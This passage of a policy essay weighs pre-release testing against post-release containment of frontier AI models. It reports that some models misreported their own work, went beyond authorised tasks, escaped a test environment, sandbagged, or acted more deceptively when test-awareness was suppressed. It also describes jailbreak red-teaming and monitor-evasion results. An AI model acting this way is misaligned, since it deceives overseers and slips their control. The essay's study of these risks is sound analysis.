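| Hacking | OpenAI | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
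| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | CB-1: help with known weapons | CB-2: help with new ones |

Google's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, one of which covers a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation.

Testers then measure how close a model comes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, but chose to add safeguards that block offensive hacking.

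The safeguards work in two stages. A detector that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when Anthropic did not try to evade the classifiers.

In this case the extra safeguards depended more on the company's judgement than on the threshold, which did not by itself require them. Such judgements can be close. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear decision than for earlier models. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, calls clear thresholds for hacking "inherently difficult" to set, because people keep finding new flaws and repairing old ones.

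### The withheld and restricted releases of 2026

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to selected defenders of important software. It waited until June to release Fable 5, a model with similar abilities, to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing it then because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

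OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking. It began releasing the model in September with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

Google found that Gemini 4 Argon could detect, verify and fix software flaws on its own. In early testing, the model found a critical flaw that other leading models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw could have exposed patients' sensitive information. Google therefore gave Argon first to vetted cyber defenders. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that the company will use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards. The restriction is temporary, and Google said in a blog post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* that it wanted to make the model generally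 available "as soon as possible".

GPT-6.1 Astra had a different fault. OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult jobs, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits without making it give up too easily. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them.

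GPT-6.1 Astra provides the best evidence that testing before release can prevent harm. Before any customer had the model, OpenAI found that it misreported its own work when acting as an agent. After release, customers would have had to notice this themselves, and detection handles this kind of fault worst. The evidence for the other restrictions is weaker, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without them. Giving fewer people access to a strong hacking model plausibly reduces the chances for misuse, but no one has measured the difference.

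### What testers found in Fable 5

Fable 5 went through more adversarial testing than most models. In this testing, people try to break a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5 this way before release.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
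| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | A working Firefox exploit, but no universal jailbreak |
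| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5 per cent of tasks completed, against 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards |

The safeguards clearly made misuse harder. Even so, Amazon's researchers reported a bypass within three days of release.

Testing had already found a weakness in the same area. UK AISI's first jailbreak, which took only hours, got answers about discovering and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic published this result on the day of release, while UK AISI was still testing. The two methods may have differed, but Anthropic knew that narrow jailbreaks existed and judged them acceptable. Some US officials evidently did not find them acceptable, although the government had taken part in the testing. Better testing would not have resolved the disagreement, because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what result would justify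 a release. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

The tests also gave attackers fewer options than they would have in practice. Competitors could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface, or rewind a conversation after a block. There could also be more attackers after release, since Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of users. If 200 million people used Fable 5 and one in 100,000 spent half an hour trying to break it, those attackers would spend 1,000 hours in total, the same as in the public competition.

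After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help the evaluators. This should give officials more time to object before release.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would with real users. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

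Anthropic found "significant" awareness of being tested in Mythos 5, which the model did not always mention in its written reasoning. To see whether this awareness affected its behaviour, researchers suppressed three patterns in the model's internal activity that go with recognising a test. Suppressing one of them made the model more willing to deceive without being asked, accept authorisation it could not verify, bypass approval steps and help with misuse. It often still wrote down a concern about a request but went ahead anyway. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects, as did altering unrelated patterns for comparison. Throughout, the model rarely helped with weapons of mass destruction or tried to preserve itself or gain power.

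This is fairly good evidence that ordinary tests make the model look somewhat safer than it is. It is weaker evidence of how much safer, because altering a model's internal activity may change its behaviour in ways unrelated to testing.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests for signs of this, and a researcher read the nine with the highest scores. None showed worrying sandbagging by the final model. In two of the nine, a version trained not to refuse requests reasoned that it should not try too hard on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic thought this had probably not affected its conclusions much. The check depends on another of the company's models noticing the problem, and on the tested model leaving some sign of it.

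Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a similar check in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Tests can miss rare behaviour even when they are run honestly. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses, a test with 4,000 trials has about a 4 per cent chance of catching it, while ten million uses after release would produce about 100 cases. Anthropic tested whether its models could deliberately act only rarely by asking them to do something harmless 1 per cent of the time. They managed it only when researchers supplied a source of randomness or told them to make one. In the other settings they never acted, so these models seem unable to carry out a strategy of rare sabotage without help, but ordinary faults can be rare without any strategy.

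### What comes to light after release

Testers can measure only the abilities they manage to draw out. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to complete a harmful side task while another model watched for suspicious behaviour. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded unnoticed. An automated search then found a better prompt, which raised the success rate to 9.2 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the original result had underestimated the model. Users have much more time than testers to find such prompts, and they connect models to tools that the testers may not have tried.

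Testers can also look for the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery.

Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents in their operations, so controls before release have not kept hostile groups from using capable models. These reports do not show how much the models helped, or whether the attackers broke through the safeguards or made requests that the safeguards were never meant to stop.

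### When testing does harm

To learn what a model can do at its worst, testers switch off its safeguards and give it tools. If the model gets out of the test environment, it does so in its most dangerous form, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI's agents used similar but less extensive methods on websites of the Australian government and the United Nations. When an outside partner tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

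Controls before release therefore also depend on containing models inside the laboratory. A government that required more testing but not secure test environments could cause more such incidents.

### Do the objections to containment apply here too?

Critics say containment is too slow, too incomplete and too dependent on goodwill. Controls before release have versions of all three faults.

Testing takes time that developers may not want to spend. UK AISI described its findings on Fable 5 as interim results from a "compressed testing window". Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, and it partly made up for its haste by blocking more than necessary, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. This was cautious, but it also diverted researchers' harmless questions.

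The thresholds also cover only a few catastrophic dangers, so a model may stay below all of them and still be useful for fraud. Nor does one developer's restraint bind its competitors. If five companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of withholding it, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent. Open-weight competitors make this worse, because a single release is permanent.

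The dependence on goodwill became clearer in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February. According to the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models, and the public may be no safer. But any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most companies probably think so.

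Anthropic paused the general release of new models in November even without the pledge. But without it, any pause is voluntary, and no US federal law requires a developer to get approval before release.

### Is an imperfect early control still worth more?

Supporters of controls before release can accept all of this and still argue that a weak control that acts before the harm is better than a strong one that acts after it. A safeguard that blocks a criminal's request prevents the crime even if nobody would have noticed it, while containment can only begin once someone notices.

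Whether the reply holds depends on how long the harm would otherwise last. Suppose a safeguard prevents a share *b* of a steady harm that would run for a period *Y*. Withdrawal after a time *T* prevents a share 1 − *T*/*Y*, provided that no harm survives it. The safeguard prevents more if

*b* > 1 − *T*/*Y*.

A safeguard that halves a year-long harm prevents more of it than withdrawing the model only if withdrawal would take more than six months. For a safeguard that prevents 95 per cent of the harm, the threshold is about 18 days. The best-documented withdrawals took days, so they would prevent more of a visible, steady harm than either safeguard. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and the 95 per cent safeguard would prevent more of a harm hidden for that long than withdrawal would.

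Withdrawing a model can't prevent a harm that happens all at once, so even a poor safeguard is better. The same is true if the model's weights are outside the developer's control and the harm no longer depends on the developer's service. The reply is therefore strongest for biological weapons, hidden intrusions and open-weight models, and weakest for faults that users can see and a developer can quickly reverse.

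In the formula, *b* is the share of harm prevented, which may be much smaller than the share of requests blocked, because a determined attacker can try again. Safeguards also inconvenience customers every day, even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Withdrawing a model disrupts customers far more, but only when a withdrawal happens.

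Anthropic did not expect its safeguards to be enough on their own. It said preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that staff could detect them before anyone used them at scale. For that reason it now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds.

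## How do researchers divide effort between prevention and containment?

Anthropic gave Fable 5 safeguards that act before any harm and monitoring that acts afterwards, and most experts would probably want both. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent at least somewhat agreed that companies working towards artificial general intelligence should assess a model's risks before release. The same share agreed that they should closely monitor models afterwards. The survey asked about each measure separately, so it doesn't show how the experts would divide a limited budget.

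Some researchers think the current division heavily favors prevention. Gruetzemacher finds that the literature on loss of control deals almost entirely with alignment and prevention. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) write in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that work on the most advanced systems concentrates on which abilities developers create and who gets access to them. Neither paper counts studies, staff or money, so these are informed impressions.

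### Stopping dangerous training runs

Barnett focuses on the earliest stage, before a dangerous model exists. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including training a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing it. He considers some countries' refusal to accept inspections reversible, because they might change their minds.

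Barnett's plan follows an international agreement that Scher and others proposed in 2025. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and check one another's compliance. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and developing the monitoring tools now, so that they could impose the ban later.

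The weak point is choosing what to ban. Barnett concedes that nobody knows what abilities a model will have before it is trained, so a limit on computing power would stop some harmless models and could miss a dangerous one trained with a better method. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, which is within the range he cites, the limit would have to fall to a thousandth of its original level in three years. This is why he also wants to restrict research, which is harder to police than data centres.

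Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspection, since they let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He admits that world leaders are unlikely to accept similar checks on AI today. His plan makes most sense to someone who thinks a single dangerous model would be intolerable.

### Rules on both sides of the release

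Anderljung and 23 co-authors, from universities, research institutes and AI companies, divide the effort more evenly. They expect dangerous abilities to appear without warning, safeguards to fail in use, and models to spread through publication, imitation or theft. They want regulation during development, at release and afterwards because these problems arise at different stages. How a developer may release a model would depend on a risk assessment.

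| Result of the assessment | Rule for release |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | Check customers' identities, limit fine-tuning and prohibit some uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Do not release, protect the weights and consider deleting them |

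After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment about every three months and keep the legal and technical ability to roll the model back quickly. Anderljung and colleagues add that customers should generally avoid uses in which a sudden rollback would be dangerous. A developer that followed this advice would give up some sales to keep the option of withdrawing the model.

The scheme works only if people can agree on which row applies. In June 2026, Anthropic and US officials reached opposite conclusions about the severity of the same jailbreak. The scheme also assumes that dangerous models remain expensive to build. Anderljung and colleagues say that if millions of people could build them, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how people use AI and defending against dangerous uses.

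O'Brien and colleagues agree that engineers should design hazards out first and use containment for the hazards that remain. Some of the work of containment comes before release. They advise developers to keep control of access to their models, and to reserve the right in contracts to restrict a model so that customers expect it. They don't say how much a developer should spend on prevention and how much on containment.

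### Using the time before an ability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes harm, and wider damage follows. Testing, safeguards and limited release act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write tailored emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up secret files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the files (defence). It can keep false documents among the real ones, so a foreign buyer cannot trust what the criminal sells (remedy). None of these measures depends on which model wrote the emails.

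This scheme groups withdrawing a model with testing it, because both control who can use an ability. Both become less effective as it gets cheaper to train a model with that ability. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of the particular defences they suggest, so their framework can help a government think of options, but it would need other evidence to choose among them.

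In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner argues that training the most capable models gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government could track the few companies able to train the very best model, but to keep a fixed ability from terrorists indefinitely, it would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough to make every large landowner a suspect.

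She proposes treating the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. If defenders get a clear forecast of an ability *F* months before the first model has it, and widely available models follow *L* months after that model, the buffer lasts

*F* + *L*.

If defences take *W* months to build, people remain exposed for *W* − *F* − *L* months, or not at all if the buffer, *F* + *L*, is longer than *W*. Better forecasting raises *F*, and slower spread raises *L*. A jailbreak in a hosted model can end the buffer early by giving attackers the ability immediately. Withdrawing the model restores whatever is left of the buffer. Containment and adaptation therefore support each other, although Toner does not discuss withdrawal.

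Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and that her argument covers people misusing AI but not people losing control of it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the most sceptical about restricting models. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that restrictions create single points of failure. A society that relies on keeping a model scarce loses its protection after one leak, and if everyone uses the same few models, one flaw exposes them all. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from a shock, with early warning systems, stronger defences and wider access to AI for defenders.

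They also reject multiplying the probability of a catastrophe (*p*) by the damage it would do (*D*), because nobody has good grounds for estimating *p*. This is a fair objection to precise values of *p* × *D*, but not to comparisons such as the effect of halving *p*.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published later by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access might help in the short run, but estimate that it gains a few months at most. They apply a higher standard to measures that respond to undemonstrated harms, burden someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. The order against Fable 5 arguably did all three, so withdrawing a model is not always milder than restricting its release.

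Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence comes from software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these tools and benefited from having better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early years of internet worms were painful, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended now. They also admit that governments have been bad at funding resilience, which is a serious problem because their strategy depends on it.

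AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. For containment, how quickly attackers adopt AI matters more than how quickly ordinary businesses do. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool.

### What older theory adds

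In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described a general version of this choice, between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which means coping with them once they appear. He argued that anticipation is best when people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it. Otherwise they waste money on dangers that never come, and have less left for the knowledge and spare resources that help against any danger. The argument assumes that society can survive its mistakes and learn from them. Banks can learn from many small frauds, but an engineered pandemic could do enormous harm before anyone learned from it.

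In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land when its value is uncertain. Building on the land is irreversible, while waiting leaves the option to build later. If better information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

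The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose the model would bring 30 units of benefit in its first year and 100 afterwards. But there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would do 900 units of harm after the first year instead of bringing the 100 units of benefit. Suppose also that a year of study would show whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | Expected value |
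|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 30 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 30 |
| Study for a year, then publish if safe | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| Host the model now, withdraw it if dangerous | 30 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 110 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting has three times as much. The expected value of hosting is higher still, even if a dangerous model does 100 units of harm before the developer withdraws it. The third row assumes that hosting brings the same benefits as publishing, that the withdrawal works, and that no copy escapes.

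Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone builds. AI developers often dispute this for their own products. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. If he is right, developers learn less by waiting, which strengthens the case for a limited, reversible release. It doesn't strengthen the case for publishing the weights, because developers can learn much the same things from a hosted model.

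In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways to make companies careful, lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it. Lawsuits work better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and lawsuits cost little when accidents are rare. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably not be sued. Shavell's theory assumes that companies respond to the costs they expect to bear.

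Frontier developers probably understand their models better than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on liability, but the size of the possible harm favours rules. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $500 billion in damage, removing the risk would be worth $5 billion to society. The company would pay at most $100 million to remove it, because it cannot lose more than it has. It might avoid liability for smaller harms too, since fraud victims rarely know which model a criminal used.

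Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson asked in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) whether lawsuits after harm and safety rules before it replace or support each other. Companies unsure how much care a court will demand may take too much or too little, and a safety rule can correct this by setting a minimum. When lawsuits are also possible, the best rule is less strict than it would be alone. This result assumes that a regulator can set the minimum sensibly and that lawsuits remain a real threat. For AI, it suggests that lighter rules before release could be enough for harms that courts can handle, but not for harms larger than a company's assets.

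Liability also bears on containment, since it can make withdrawing a faulty model the cheaper choice for its developer.

### Does a working switch encourage riskier releases?

A developer that trusts its ability to withdraw a model might test it less. Economists have argued about similar effects since 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that compulsory safety features led drivers to drive more dangerously, enough to offset the lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that belts saved lives, with no clear sign that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. The effect seems to vary from case to case, so judging whether it applies to AI requires evidence about AI developers.

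Three kinds of evidence would support the worry:

- Companies test for less time, or accept worse results, after they improve their ability to withdraw models.
- Companies with better withdrawal procedures release riskier models than similar companies without them.
- Internal records show managers citing the possibility of withdrawal as a reason to skip a test.

Even then, the public would be worse off only if *p* rose by a larger factor than *D* fell.

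The public record contains hints but nothing close to such a test. OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, in deciding to release Fable 5, both gave some weight to monitoring after release when judging whether a model was safe enough. But Anthropic also tested the safeguards heavily, so its confidence in detection had not replaced testing.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their monitoring, and in the autumn both held back new models. This is only weak evidence against the worry that better containment makes companies reckless, because the summer's incidents probably caused both the better monitoring and the greater caution.

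Supporters of containment can also argue that a credible power to withdraw models makes developers more careful. Suppose a company could earn $50 million by skipping a month of tests, but doing so would raise the chance of a forced withdrawal from 2 to 10 per cent. If a withdrawal would cost it $1 billion, skipping the tests adds $80 million to its expected losses, so it would do better to run them. If a withdrawal would cost only $500 million, the added loss is $40 million, and the company would still profit from skipping them.

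This reply works when someone other than the developer holds the power. A switch that only the company can use threatens nobody, and may make managers more relaxed. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, which fits the idea of discipline. But the order also did Anthropic a lot of harm over a weakness that may have been minor, and a developer punished this way might learn to avoid officials as much as it learns to avoid danger.

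Ready substitutes and quick restoration make a company more willing to withdraw its model, but they also weaken its incentive to test carefully, because withdrawal costs less. If they cut the cost of withdrawal to $100 million in the example, skipping the tests would add only $8 million to expected losses. To preserve that incentive, a government would have to fine companies for careless testing, and keep the fine separate from the withdrawal so that companies did not hesitate to pull a faulty model.

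### Three cases

The positions are easier to compare on particular harms. None of the researchers discussed exactly these cases, so the table applies their general arguments.

| Position | Hosted chatbot gives fraud advice | Hosted model has a serious cyber jailbreak | Open-weight model helps make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Outside his main concern | Prevent training, if the model could cause a catastrophe | Prevent training |
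| Anderljung and colleagues | Ordinary law and monitoring | Stronger safeguards, identity checks, rollback | Do not publish the weights |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filters and account bans | Full withdrawal if filters fail | Keep the model hosted from the start |
| Bernardi and colleagues, Toner | Defences against fraud | Repair vulnerable systems before the ability spreads | Delay the spread, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment |
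| Narayanan and Kapoor | Defences against fraud | Short-term limits, with help for poorly defended organisations | Screen DNA orders, whatever the source of the knowledge |

Suppose criminals use a chatbot's fraud advice to steal $1 million a day, and 60 per cent of the losses would continue after the chatbot was withdrawn because the criminals would switch to other models. Withdrawal would then reduce losses to $600,000 a day. If banks stopped half of the thefts by delaying suspicious payments, daily losses would be $500,000 without withdrawal and $300,000 with it. The positions differ little here because the harm is repairable, a developer can block the advice quickly, and few people would ban the training of a chatbot to prevent it.

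O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical cyber jailbreak in which someone leaks the weights of a rival company's model, and users write attacks with it that defeat a hosted model's filters. The hosted model's developer cannot fix the gaps fast enough. It considers keeping trusted customers online but decides that attackers could hack into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone. It then obtains the leaked model, uses it to train better filters, tests them and restores the service.

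The withdrawal gives defenders time, and how they use that time matters as much as the withdrawal itself. Suppose open models trail the hosted model by six months, and hospitals need nine months to repair the flaws the hosted model can find. If nobody withdraws the model, hospitals are exposed for nine months. If the developer withdraws it three days after release, they are exposed for those three days and then for three months once open models catch up. If the developer also warns hospitals three months before release, they finish their repairs as open models catch up and are exposed only for the three days.

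Narayanan and Kapoor would stress the repairs, and O'Brien and colleagues would stress the withdrawal, but in this example each measure is much less useful without the other. Barnett would still object if the model were catastrophically dangerous, because its weights would still exist after the withdrawal and could leak later.

Withdrawing a model does almost nothing once people have downloaded its weights, so effort has to go into prevention before release or defences outside the model. Anderljung and colleagues describe a model with severe risks and some safe uses, an assistant that can help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them. They would allow it only with strong safeguards, which rules out publishing the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker would still need materials, special equipment and practical skill. Screening orders for synthetic DNA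 would hinder attackers who learned from a book as well as those who used AI.

Suppose the risk would be spread evenly over five years. If a developer withholds its model's weights but a rival publishes an equally capable model a year later, withholding removes 20 per cent of the risk. If screening takes a year to set up and then stops 80 per cent of attempts, it removes 64 per cent. Doing both removes 84 per cent, because the delay covers the year before screening is ready.

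These figures depend on whether the rival trains such a model. If Barnett's agreement stopped every country from doing so for the whole five years, it would remove all of this risk, and screening would add nothing against it. Toner doubts that governments could keep a given level of capability scarce for that long without increasingly intrusive controls, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Barnett replies that governments have not yet tried, and that chips are still concentrated enough for them to start.
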